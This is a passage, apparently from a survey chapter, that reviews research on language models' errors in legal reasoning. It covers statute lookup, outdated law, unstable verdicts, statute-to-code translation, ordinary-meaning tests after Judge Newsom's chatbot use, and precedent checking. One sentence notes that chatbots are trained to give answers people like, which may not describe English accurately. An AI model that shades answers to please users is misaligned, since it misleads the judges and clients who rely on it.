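GPT-3's confusion of (C) with (D) led the same team to test whether models can find a passage by its number, which is a more basic skill. *BLT* (Basic Legal Text) (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) gave models witness transcripts, invented statutes and real sections of the US Code, and asked them to copy the text at a given citation, give the citation for a given text, or match defined terms to the places that define them. A new paralegal should score close to 100% on these tasks.

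On the shortest invented statutes, which fit within about 4,000 tokens, GPT-4 copied the right subsection 97% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 63%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% on the shortest statutes to 18% on the longest, which ran up to 128,000 tokens. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. They do show that a model can make a mistake before it starts reasoning, by reading the wrong line.

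One test separates this kind of lookup error from reliance on memory. The team took a real subsection and made a small change that altered its meaning, such as adding one to a number or replacing "and" with "or" or "shall" with "may". They then asked the model for the exact text of the altered subsection. A model that returns a different subsection has made a lookup error, while one that returns the original wording has evidently relied on what it learned in training.

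In 1,000 such prompts, GPT-4 Turbo returned the original wording 44 times, Claude 2.1 17 times, GPT-4o 10 times and a version of Google's PaLM 2 four times. Reliance on memory was therefore fairly rare, and models more often returned the wrong subsection. But the test only involved copying, and a model might copy an amended rule correctly and still apply the familiar one when advising someone.

Better lookup does not fix every error in applying a statute. After further training on BLT examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 98% to 100% on all the short lookup tasks, but its accuracy on 276 SARA cases rose only from 54.3% to 60.9%. If its lookup skill carried over to the tax sections, most of the remaining errors must have come from how the model used the text after finding it.

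### Losing a step in a longer chain

*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that shows which step in a chain of reasoning a model gets wrong. It concerns the exemptions in American bankruptcy law, which let debtors keep some property from their creditors. For instance, an exemption might protect up to $4,450 of a car's value. Lawyers encoded the statutes and classified more than 500 assets, and a program used this to generate cases and compute the correct answers.

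The work runs in five steps. The model has to:

1. decide which states' or federal exemptions the debtor may use;
2. match each asset to the exemptions that could cover it;
3. apply the dollar limits;
4. work out the smallest total value that must stay unprotected;
5. set out the best plan, asset by asset.

The first step is to identify the relevant state, which is normally the one where the debtor lived for the 730 days before filing. If the debtor moved between states during that period, the fallback is the state where they lived for most of the 180 days before that period began.

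Servantez and colleagues gave 13 models the relevant statutes, so none had to recall the law. They mainly report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when an answer includes wrong items or omits right ones. GPT-5 scored 0.933 on the final step in the basic set, 0.744 in the intermediate set and 0.404 in the advanced set. No model scored above 0.63 on any step in the advanced set.

When complications were added one at a time, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, chose the applicable exemptions almost perfectly in cases with a single past home. Going from three past homes to four lowered each of these models' scores by at least 0.145 points. The number of assets affected the strongest models much less. GPT-5's score on the final step fell by only 0.034 when a case grew from two assets to eight.

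Irrelevant facts also lowered scores more in longer tasks. One generated case mentions that a debtor spent 28 days in Arizona on a boating course, which doesn't change where she lives for legal purposes. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly ignored such details and unfounded opinions in the first four steps. On the fifth step, they substantially lowered the score of every reasoning model.

A poor final plan may come from a mistake in planning or from an earlier mistake that the model carried forward. To tell the two apart, Servantez and colleagues put correct answers to earlier steps in the prompt. Scores usually rose, and they conclude that carried-over errors are a major cause of failure. The equivalent in Ana's case would be to tell a model that her trailer keeps its exemption and then ask whether she needs a permit. If a model that first answered wrongly now answers correctly, its mistake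 was at section 3 or 4.

Four of the six reasoning models did worse at calculating the unprotected total when they were given correct answers about exemptions or their limits. The team suspects that partial solutions disrupt these models because their training rewards solving a problem from start to finish, but it did not test this explanation.

Reasoning models still did better overall than the others, most clearly on the later steps. In the advanced version of the final step, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.518, compared with 0.240 for GPT-4.1, the best of the large models without reasoning. On the first step, however, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had the top score in the advanced set, 0.627. Reasoning evidently helped more with combining rules than with working out whose rules applied. All 13 models are from 2024 or 2025. The statutes leave out vague standards such as "reasonably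 necessary", so real cases would be harder in at least that respect.

### The wrong version of the law

A model can follow every step correctly and still be wrong because it starts from text that doesn't govern the events. China's Civil Code, for example, took effect in January 2021 and replaced several older statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law. Courts still apply the old statutes to many disputes about earlier events, but they apply the Code in some cases, such as when it fills a gap or better protects the parties' rights.

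In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half applying the Code and half the older statutes. They gave the models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and asked for the applicable provisions. An answer earned credit for a provision only if it also gave the right version.

With reasoning settings turned up, all nine models scored above 0.70 when the Code applied and below 0.25 when older law did. Depending on the model, between 69% and 94% of the errors came from citing the Code where an older statute governed. A benchmark of mainly recent disputes would have hidden this weakness.

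Simple ignorance of the old law is an unlikely explanation for the models' errors. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or its predecessor, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about when each version applies. These tests don't prove that the models knew everything they needed, because choosing between two named statutes is easier than finding the decisive event in a messy dispute.

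Extra reasoning seldom helped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 0.03 on the old-law cases at every setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. GPT-5.4 did improve, from 0.021 with no reasoning to 0.237 at its high setting. Qwen3-30B, a small model, got the best score without a hint, 0.292, with reasoning switched off. Its reasoning version scored 0.020.

A short reminder to pay attention to the timing of events and to retroactivity made more difference, even though it did not specify which version to choose. Gemini's score rose to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4's, at the high setting, to 0.416. Claude Opus 4.6's rose only to between 0.10 and 0.13. Apparently most of the models could consider the older law but did not do so without prompting. This comparison used only old-law cases, so it cannot show whether the reminder also makes models apply old law where the Code governs.

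Sometimes a model has never seen the version of a statute that applies. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used a language model to help write questions about amended German statutes, and had legal experts check the questions. In one, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 objecting to the termination of a lease. The objection is valid because the Civil Code has accepted text form since 1 January 2025. Before that, the tenant would have had to sign a letter by hand.

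ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of 115 questions about changes made after the models' training data ended, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so on 24%. Claude's score was lower partly because it declined to answer 22 questions. Many questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have got about half of those right. Neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any question.

Prior and colleagues then added a search system that took the date of the events from the question and retrieved only provisions in force at that time. Right outcomes rose to between 83% and 87%, and fully correct reasoning to between 46% and 51%. Outdated knowledge therefore accounted for most of the wrong outcomes. About half the explanations were still flawed, and those flaws must have had other causes, such as a missing or misread provision. A language model graded the answers, though its grades matched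 a legal expert's well on a sample.

The same filter helped when the models had to apply an older version of a statute. In one of 113 such questions, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without a judge's approval. This was unlawful at the time, but an amendment in August 2017 allowed it. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on 35% of these questions unaided and on about 80% with the filtered search. ChatGPT-5.2 improved from 50% to 73%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved less, from 37% to at most 50%.

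A date filter works well when the question contains one obvious date. The Chinese disputes often involve several dates, such as those of a contract's signing, its breach and the lawsuit. Someone must decide which date counts before a filter can be useful.

A provision in force may not apply yet. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) gives the example of a tax statute that takes effect in October but covers only taxable events from the following January. Conversely, a more lenient criminal law can apply to acts committed before the legislature passed it. A filter that checks only whether a text was in force would get both cases wrong.

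Expired rules can also remain in current documents. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that the official consolidated text of a South Korean decree on small businesses still has a transitional provision from 2014 at the end, though the provision ceased to have effect long ago. A model given the latest official text could quote this provision accurately and still be wrong to apply it.

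*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) explains that amending acts typically give only the new wording, without the text it replaces. If a lawyer pastes in only the amending act, the model has to supply the rest of the statute from memory. If it recalls that text incorrectly, it can appear to have used the wrong version of the statute.

### Asking the same question twenty times

A lawyer who doubts a model's answer might ask again. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested how often the answer changes, using 500 decisions in which a panel of federal appeal judges had split. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each case to its facts and the best arguments for both sides, with the names changed. They then asked three models, twenty times each per case, which party should win. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks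 words, to zero.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The team also tested o1 on 50 questions, and its answer changed on 14 of them (28%). OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, so some variation was expected.

These reversals differ from dropping section 4 of the trailer Act, because a legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments or interests differently each time, much as the judges had. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the same model sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it didn't.

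Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most stable of the three models, but it agreed with the courts only 52.9% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. As in the 2024 recall tests, repeating a question can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. For the trailer Act, asking about both a five-day hire and a ten-day hire is a better check, because section 4 treats them differently.

### Translating statutes into code

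Computers are good at applying exceptions in order, so researchers have tried having models translate statutes into programs. A correct rule for the trailer Act, for something already known to be a vehicle, might be:

`permit = on_road and (not trailer or (hired and days >= 7))`

Once someone has written this line, the computer will never forget the seven-day limit. SARA shows how much this can achieve, since Prolog solves all 376 cases. But people wrote that translation by hand, and a model that does the translating can make the same mistakes it would make in prose. It could write:

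`permit = on_road and (not trailer or hired)`

This line runs and looks reasonable. It also gives the correct answer for cars, private trailers and ten-day hires.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that Lorenzo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate French tax law into Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, and that 88.8% of the output was syntactically valid. That figure measures only whether the code follows Catala's grammar, a test both trailer rules above would pass. Reasoning may help make the translation accurate. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes earlier work on laws and insurance contracts in which the reasoning model o1-preview was significantly better than GPT-4o at writing accurate Prolog queries.

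*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small trial that shows how the two kinds of error differ. In a warm-up exercise, the model called a function that doesn't exist, and the program failed at once. In three of the four main attempts, the code ran but meant something other than the original statement. One check came out true whatever the facts were, and the code also left out the period the rule covered. The researchers had accepted that translation as correct and noticed the errors only while preparing the paper. Four attempts are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that people can approve a program that runs even though it misstates a rule.

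Translating a statute into a program also forces choices that the statute leaves open. If Ana lets her trailer for four days and then renews for another four, the Act doesn't settle whether that is one hire of eight days or two of four, but the program must count it one way or the other. A study of Europe's data protection law, cited in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), found that machine-written rules failed mostly because of such choices about how to represent the law, and less often because of faulty logic.

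One safeguard is to produce two versions independently and compare their results. In *Time as Structure* (2026), a model extracted dates and periods from legal documents, and Catala programs recalculated them. Of the 45 programs generated, 40 ran. Where both methods covered the same item, they agreed 14 times and gave different values six times. In five more cases, one gave a date and the other a duration. One disagreement exposed a period that the extraction had misread because of scanning errors.

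Only 19 of the 45 documents yielded any item that both methods covered, which limited what the check could cover. If both methods start from the same misread date, they will produce the same wrong result. For the trailer Act, comparing the two lines of code would single out the five-day hire for review, but it would miss the error if both translations had dropped section 4.

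## How models handle ordinary meaning and legislative intent

A reader can have the right version of a statute, follow every exception and still not know whether the statute applies. In 1885 Congress made it illegal to bring a foreigner to the United States under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". A New York church then hired a clergyman from England, and the government sued the church. The case, *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), raised three questions that are easy to confuse.

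In Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States, the Supreme Court accepted that the church's contract with a clergyman fell within the letter of the statute, since a clergyman performs a service of some kind in the ordinary meaning of the words. The legislators' intent was narrower. A Senate committee had written that it would have preferred the words "manual labor", but it left the bill unchanged because it expected courts to read it that way and wanted it to pass before Congress adjourned. The Court thought the law's purpose was to stop employers from importing cheap unskilled labourers, and it ruled for the church.

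A judge who looked only at the text might have ruled the other way. The statute exempted actors, lecturers and singers, among others, but not the clergy. Congress would hardly have needed to exempt singers if the ban covered only manual work.

### Evidence of meaning, intent and purpose

Judges look for the ordinary meaning of a word using their own sense of the language, dictionaries, and corpus linguistics, which involves searching large collections of text. Some have also looked at surveys. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts suggesting that a poll of 100 ordinary English speakers would probably be the most useful method.

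Evidence of intent comes from the legislature's records, such as committee reports, debates, earlier drafts and rejected amendments. These records can be ambiguous. Legislators may vote down an amendment because they dislike it or because they think the bill already covers the point.

Evidence of a statute's purpose can come from its structure, the problem that prompted it, or reasons given in its text. European Union laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislature's reasons for acting. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) quotes a recital from the EU's AI Act, according to which AI systems meant to help judges interpret the law should count as high-risk because they could affect democracy, the rule of law and individual freedoms. A user can check a model's description of this purpose against the recital.

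Some judges reject legislative intent as a guide. The best known was Justice Scalia, who dissented in *Smith v. United States*. He argued that Congress enacts the text of a statute and not the committee reports, that hundreds of legislators may vote for the same words for different reasons, and that a judge can usually find a helpful remark somewhere in a long debate. Under a strict form of his approach, called textualism, even a perfect summary of a committee report is irrelevant. According to Waldon and colleagues, the Supreme Court now applies some version of textualism in virtually every statutory case, although the justices still often cite purpose.

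### How a model can supply a purpose without evidence

Section 4 of the invented trailer Act preserves an exemption when someone lets a trailer for under seven days. The Act gives no reasons for this and has no drafting history. If a user asks why the rule exists, a model might still reply that the legislature wanted to spare occasional lenders unnecessary burdens while keeping oversight of commercial operators. This answer is fluent and plausible, but a model can produce it from the subject alone, because policy writing often mentions permits, small traders and administrative burdens together. In a real statute, the seven-day limit might be a compromise between two chambers, or a drafter might have copied it from an older law.

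Lawyers infer a statute's purpose from its text, and a model can reasonably do the same if it presents the result as an inference. The model makes a mistake when it writes "the legislature intended" and nobody has checked what the legislators said.

If the model then cites a committee report that doesn't exist, a search of the official record can expose the fabrication. A real statement attributed to the wrong people is harder to catch. In 1964 Representative Howard Smith, who opposed the Civil Rights Act, proposed the amendment that added sex to its ban on job discrimination. Historians still argue about whether he was trying to defeat the bill, and many who voted for the amendment had other reasons. A model could cite genuine speeches and still misrepresent Smith's motive as the intent of Congress. This mistake resembles attributing a dissent to the court, an error that the models in the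 PARCEL test missed more often than a reversed outcome.

Researchers have checked thousands of generated case citations but have rarely tested directly how models handle legislative history. There is therefore less evidence that models invent legislative intent than that they invent or misdescribe cases. The claim about intent is mostly inferred from how models generate text and from their errors with court judgments. A direct test could give a model the full record of a bill, ask what the committee, the sponsor and the opponents each wanted, and include questions that the record doesn't answer.

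The closest experiment concerns contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models correctly predicted nearly all the commercially normal terms but only about 60% of the unusual ones. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one third from the contract's own language.

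Models may well show the same pattern with statutes, usually guessing the purpose of a conventional provision correctly and doing worse when the legislature struck an odd bargain. Arbel and Hoffman think their method might extend to statutes but have not tried it. In their tests, the parties had agreed on every hidden term, but legislators sometimes choose vague words because they can't agree, and then there is no shared intention to recover.

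### Judge Newsom's experiments

Legal scholars, including Arbel and Hoffman, had already proposed using language models to interpret legal texts when Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court tried it in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline for a family, and a girl was later injured on it. His insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping", so the parties disputed whether the installation counted as landscaping.

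Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." The response defined it as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, with examples such as planting trees and installing paths, fences and water features. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT's answer was that it can be. Google's Bard produced a similar definition but a less definite answer about the trampoline.

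Colorado Lawyer (2026) explains that the court ruled against Snell because he had denied in his insurance application that he did any "recreational or playground equipment construction". The chatbots' answers did not decide the case. Newsom discussed the chatbots in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the outcome. EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) reproduces the passage in which he suggests that judges consider using them and says he has "said the unsayable".

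Newsom argues mainly that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from writing as varied as novels, gossip columns and comment threads. They can also use context to tell a baseball bat from the animal. They are cheap to use, whereas few judges have the time or money to run a survey. And a judge can publish the exact questions and answers, while judges who rely on dictionaries rarely explain why they chose one definition over another.

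Newsom also listed several risks. Models can hallucinate, litigants might try to manipulate them, and people who write little online may be underrepresented in the training data. In an example of his that Corbo recounts, ChatGPT defined "toboggan" only as a sled, though in some regions the word means a knitted cap. Newsom concluded that courts should use a chatbot like a dictionary, to learn how people use a word, and not to apply the word to particular facts, although his own question about the trampoline did apply a word to particular facts.

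In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the sentencing guidelines increased the penalty if anyone was "physically restrained". The majority followed the court's earlier decisions and applied the increase. Newsom had asked Claude twice for the phrase's ordinary meaning and received slightly different answers. This worried him, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. Nearly all 30 answers involved physical force, a barrier, or some other contact with a body or an object. Pointing a gun at someone does not obviously fit that description.

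Newsom found the similarity reassuring and proposed using models alongside the traditional tools. Miller, in the 2025 student note *Extraordinary Meaning*, also thinks courts should discuss models before ruling them out.

### The case against asking a chatbot directly

Waldon and colleagues, who work in linguistics and law, argue that judges should not ask a chatbot what a legal term means. Their first objection is that the chatbot's answer does not summarise usage. A corpus linguist can count how often writers apply "landscaping" to trampolines, but a chatbot asked for a definition does not do this. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, think its answer probably draws more on what people have written about words, in dictionaries and online discussions, than on how people use them. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people like, which may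 not describe English accurately.

Another objection is that nobody can fully reproduce a judge's conversation with a commercial chatbot. The developer adds hidden instructions and can change them at any time. Earlier conversations may affect the answer, and the software chooses words partly at random. Waldon and colleagues describe a test by Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. It answered yes 68 times, that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense 18 times, and that it could be under certain conditions 14 times. When Lee and Egbert told ChatGPT in a conversation that its yes was wrong and asked again, it answered that landscaping typically doesn't include such an installation.

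A careful judge could avoid these problems by asking many times and never arguing with the chatbot. Waldon and colleagues therefore tried to get opposite answers without obviously biased questions. They used Ministral 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and fixed its settings so that others could repeat the test. Newsom's questions produced answers much like those he had received, but subtle changes to their wording could reverse the model's judgment.

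Waldon and colleagues chose these changes to produce a reversal, and they tested one model on two phrases with a single sample for each question. They call the experiment a proof of concept. It shows that a judge could get either answer while appearing neutral, but not how often an innocent change of wording would matter. They suggest that judges could still use chatbots in interpretation to look for arguments they have missed.

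Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) separates two problems with using models to find ordinary meaning. Purushothama and colleagues describe them as a reliability gap, because models do not always give consistent answers, and an epistemic gap, because even a consistent answer may not reflect how people understand the words.

### What happens when researchers reword the question

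Purushothama and colleagues measured both gaps with 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In an earlier study, more than 1,300 Americans had judged whether each policyholder was covered. The team asked 15 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, about the same scenarios, wording each question in nine ways. For example, they changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or asked whether the model agreed that the person was *not* covered.

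Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment in all nine forms. Six models, which Purushothama and colleagues compare to stopped clocks, each gave the same answer to the basic question in at least 92% of scenarios, and three of them did so in every scenario.

But unanimity is a strict test, because one of the nine forms asks whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, which can confuse people too. The table uses a looser measure, calculated from the team's counts: the share of scenarios in which at least seven forms produced the same judgment. It covers GPT-4 and the models with at least 7 billion parameters that were trained to follow instructions. Random answers would meet this threshold in 18% of scenarios. The last column shows how often each model's probabilities predicted the majority human view, using the question form that worked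 best for that model.

| Model | Same judgment in at least 7 of 9 forms | Predicted human majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91% | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | 71% | 60% |
| Llama 8B | 67% | 67% |
| Llama 70B | 58% | 79% |
| Ministral 8B | 36% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22% | 64% |

GPT-4 was far more stable than the headline result suggests. Gemma was also fairly stable, but its answers carried almost no information, since always predicting "covered" would have matched the human majority in 61% of scenarios. The team also set each model's cut-off using the human answers, which a judge would not have, so these prediction rates are generous.

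In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source, such as a burst pipe or faulty appliance". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people agreed, so its answer was wrong about what ordinary people think. A court might still find for her, because American courts commonly resolve ambiguity in a policy against the insurer.

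Eric Martínez found a similar figure using actual court disputes over ordinary meaning. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of his questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can track public understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning of its errors. The two sides mostly agree on the numbers but disagree about whether to compare the model with a judge's unaided intuition or with the standard a court should demand of evidence.

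### How often a new wording changes the verdict

Law professor Jonathan Choi tested less contrived changes of wording in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. As Purushothama and colleagues describe the study, he took five contract disputes from an earlier article by Arbel and Hoffman and had Claude 3.5 paraphrase each one 2,000 times. He found that the models' judgments varied considerably with the wording, whichever model he used and however he extracted them. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may reflect real differences between the questions.

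Arbel and Hoffman respond that Choi measured how widely the models' judgments spread, not how often the verdict changed. They used his published figures to estimate how often paraphrasing reversed GPT-4.1's verdict in five disputes. The estimates were at most 1.8% and 3.0% of paraphrases in two disputes, 2–9% in a third, and 28–52% and 31–47% in the other two. Arbel and Hoffman are defending their own proposal, and even if their estimates are right, the verdict depended heavily on phrasing in two of the five disputes. All five came from contested appeals, where a judge is most likely to want help.

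They also calculate that, on questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the human average. The figure was 19.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1, so asking a model was about as informative as asking one person at random. A court that wants to know what people think could instead poll 100 randomly chosen people, whose average answer would typically fall within two or three points of the true average.

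### Newer models and simulated surveys

Most of the models in these tests are small or old. Purushothama and colleagues chose them partly to test Newsom's premise that a vast amount of training text is enough. In a follow-up they describe, Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, but its judgments still did not match people's well. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which discusses the same line of research, also concludes that leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than small ones but still give some implausible answers. Better models may therefore remove much of the instability but still not match human judgment.

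Kruse (2026) reports a more favourable result with a different method. He had GPT-4o simulate the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the meaning of "vehicle", using realistic demographic profiles. The distribution of simulated answers did not differ significantly from that of the human answers. This method comes closer to what a judge wants to know because it estimates how opinion divides instead of giving one definition. But the survey was several years old, and GPT-4o may have learned about its results in training, as Kruse discusses. The study also covers only one word, which is much debated. A stronger test would use new words and compare the simulated answers with an unpublished survey.

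### Telling an error from a defensible reading

Newsom's question about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" assumes that the word has a single ordinary meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that most critics ask whether a model can give the correct answer and pay less attention to whether a single correct answer exists. If half of English speakers would call installing a trampoline landscaping and half would not, a plain "yes" is misleading because it hides the disagreement.

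Grading by experts can also hide reasonable disagreement about what a text means. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. The grading rules could be coherently read to place an answer that lacked the decisive citation in either tier 7 or tier 4. Two examiners took one reading and the third took the other. Of the models, 22 graded at or near the majority's reading, and none consistently followed the third examiner's. A test that rewards agreement with most examiners would count the third examiner's reading as a mistake.

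The same thing can happen when a benchmark treats a court's decision as the only right answer. In the split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, disagreement with the court was poor evidence of a misreading, because sound analysis could support either side. The models' switching between sides was still a defect, because a client would have received different advice for reasons unrelated to the case.

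A tester can separate these problems by first checking the parts of an answer that have a definite source, such as the words of the statute, the date of the amendment and who made a statement in committee. A mistake there is an error under any theory of interpretation. To assess the model's interpretation, the tester can ask several lawyers to read the statute independently, without seeing the model's answer, and record how they divide. If nearly all of them reject the model's reading and can point to the word or provision it ignores, the tester has good grounds to call it an error. If they split, the answer should include both views, and the tester can fairly deduct marks if it presents either as settled.

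Whether a model's answer is correct also depends on what the user asked. If a model says that trading a gun for drugs is not "using" a firearm, its claim is defensible as a description of ordinary English, and Scalia made the same argument in his *Smith* dissent. But the claim is wrong about what the American statute means in court, because the majority held the opposite.

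## How precedents and doctrines are misapplied

A lawyer who knows what a court held still has to decide whether the decision governs a new dispute. This takes five steps:

1. identify the holding;
2. check that the decision binds the court hearing the new case;
3. check what later courts and legislatures have done to it;
4. compare the facts that mattered;
5. apply the rule or distinguish the case.

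A model can be wrong about which court decided a case, whether a later court overruled it, or whether two cases are alike in the way that matters. Anyone with a good legal database can check the first two, but the third is harder to check.

### A car stolen from a garage

In an invented example, Priya leaves her car overnight in a staffed garage. She takes a ticket from the attendant, locks the car and keeps the keys. A thief takes the car, and she sues the garage. Under her state's law, she must prove that the garage took control of the car and failed to take reasonable care of it. The state's supreme court has applied this rule twice.

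| | *Hale v. Dockside Garage* | *Marsh v. Quay Moorings* | Priya's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen property | car | boat | car |
| Place | staffed garage | marina | staffed garage |
| Arrangement | overnight ticket | yearly contract | overnight ticket |
| Who kept the keys | the garage | the owner | the owner |
| Result | owner won | owner lost | ? |

Priya's claim shares nearly all its vocabulary with *Hale*. But the court ruled for Hale because an attendant who holds the keys controls the car, and it ruled against Marsh because the marina had no control over a boat that only its owner could start. Priya kept her keys, so she is in Marsh's position. A model that matched cases on their surface facts would predict that she wins under *Hale*.

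A model could also start from the wrong rule. If the court in *Hale* had remarked that garages charging overnight rates ought to employ a guard, that would be dicta, and a model that presented it as the holding would mislead Priya into thinking she had a claim. Or the model might apply a test from a neighbouring state, where courts ask only whether the garage could have foreseen the theft. Priya's court may find that test persuasive but does not have to follow it. A federal court in Pennsylvania found that a 2025 motion cited authorities from the wrong jurisdiction, among other faults, though one motion isn't enough to tell how often models make this mistake.

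Even the right rule from the right court may be out of date. If the court overruled *Hale* last year, the *Hale* opinion will not show that, so a model given only that opinion can summarise it accurately and still give bad advice.

The last step is to apply every element of the rule. Even if Priya had given her keys to the attendant, she would still have to prove that the garage failed to take reasonable care. A model's answer that went straight from control to liability would omit half the rule, much as a reader of the trailer Act might overlook section 4.

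### Checking whether a case is still good law

The professional editors who compile citators such as Shepard's and KeyCite flag later opinions that treat a case negatively, but they make mistakes too. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites two comparisons of these services, from 2000 and 2018, which found that the services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments.

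Demir and Canbaz took 239 pairs of American cases from Paul Hellyer's 2018 study and asked four models how the later case in each pair had treated the earlier one. The possible answers were that the later case had invalidated the earlier one, criticised or questioned it, limited or distinguished it, noted a conflict among authorities, or cited it neutrally. Some pairs had more than one acceptable answer.

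Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an acceptable answer for 79.1% of the 239 pairs, but a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of them. When the models had to choose among 16 finer labels, GPT-5-mini did best with 67.7%, compared with about 55% for always answering "distinguished". Showing the models three solved examples often lowered their scores, and GPT-5-mini's score on the finer labels fell to 57.6%.

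The most dangerous mistake is to treat an invalidated case as good law. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recognise nine of the 30 invalidated cases. To give such mistakes more weight, Demir and Canbaz placed the five answers on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and measured how far each answer was from an acceptable one. Gemini's average distance was 0.39, and more than half of its answers were exactly right. But a low average can still include a few disastrous errors, so a lawyer would learn more from the nine missed cases.

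Some other errors are debatable. One court declined to follow *In re Matthews* because its rule led to "unintended and inequitable results". A model answered that the court had criticised the case, while the answer key listed it as not followed. Both descriptions are accurate. The mistake about *Kail v. Heckler* was clearer. The later court had corrected a claimant who read *Kail* too broadly, but the model answered that the court had narrowed *Kail*. The answer confused a party's argument with the precedent, an error that also occurs in summaries of single judgments.

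The paper is unclear about how much text the models had to read. Its description of the prompts mentions only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case, but its limitations section refers to the full opinion, which averaged about 7,300 tokens. All the pairs came from citations that a commercial service had flagged as negative, sometimes wrongly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model would find one damaging citation among hundreds of harmless ones, which is the harder part of a citator's work.

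### Finding the case that a court overruled

*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, includes an overruling task in which a model reads an excerpt and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision. It should be harder to find the relevant passage in a full opinion, or to work out which of the many cited cases it refers to.

In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested whether models could identify overruled precedents, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions. In each pair, a majority explicitly overruled the earlier case. The models received the full text of the later decision, including any concurrences and dissents, and had to name what it overruled. The median text was about 17,600 words.

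Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case in 73.3% of the decisions, GPT-5 in 71.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 33.5%. Two other models did so in about 2% or less. One of them, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, got the best score of any model on the hardest task in another study by the same group. Scores this low on a question whose answer is in the supplied text may reflect a problem with the test setup as well as a weakness in the model.

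Some of the wrong answers were incomplete. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), which allowed juries in death penalty cases to hear about the effect of a murder on the victim's family, the Court overruled both *Booth v. Maryland* and *South Carolina v. Gathers*. One response named only *Gathers*, so a lawyer relying on it could keep citing *Booth*, the more important of the two. Other responses named a case that the opinion mentions but does not overrule. The strangest answer came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which named *Miles v. Graham* as the case overruled by *Garland v. Washington* (1914), although the Court decided *Miles* eleven years after *Garland*.

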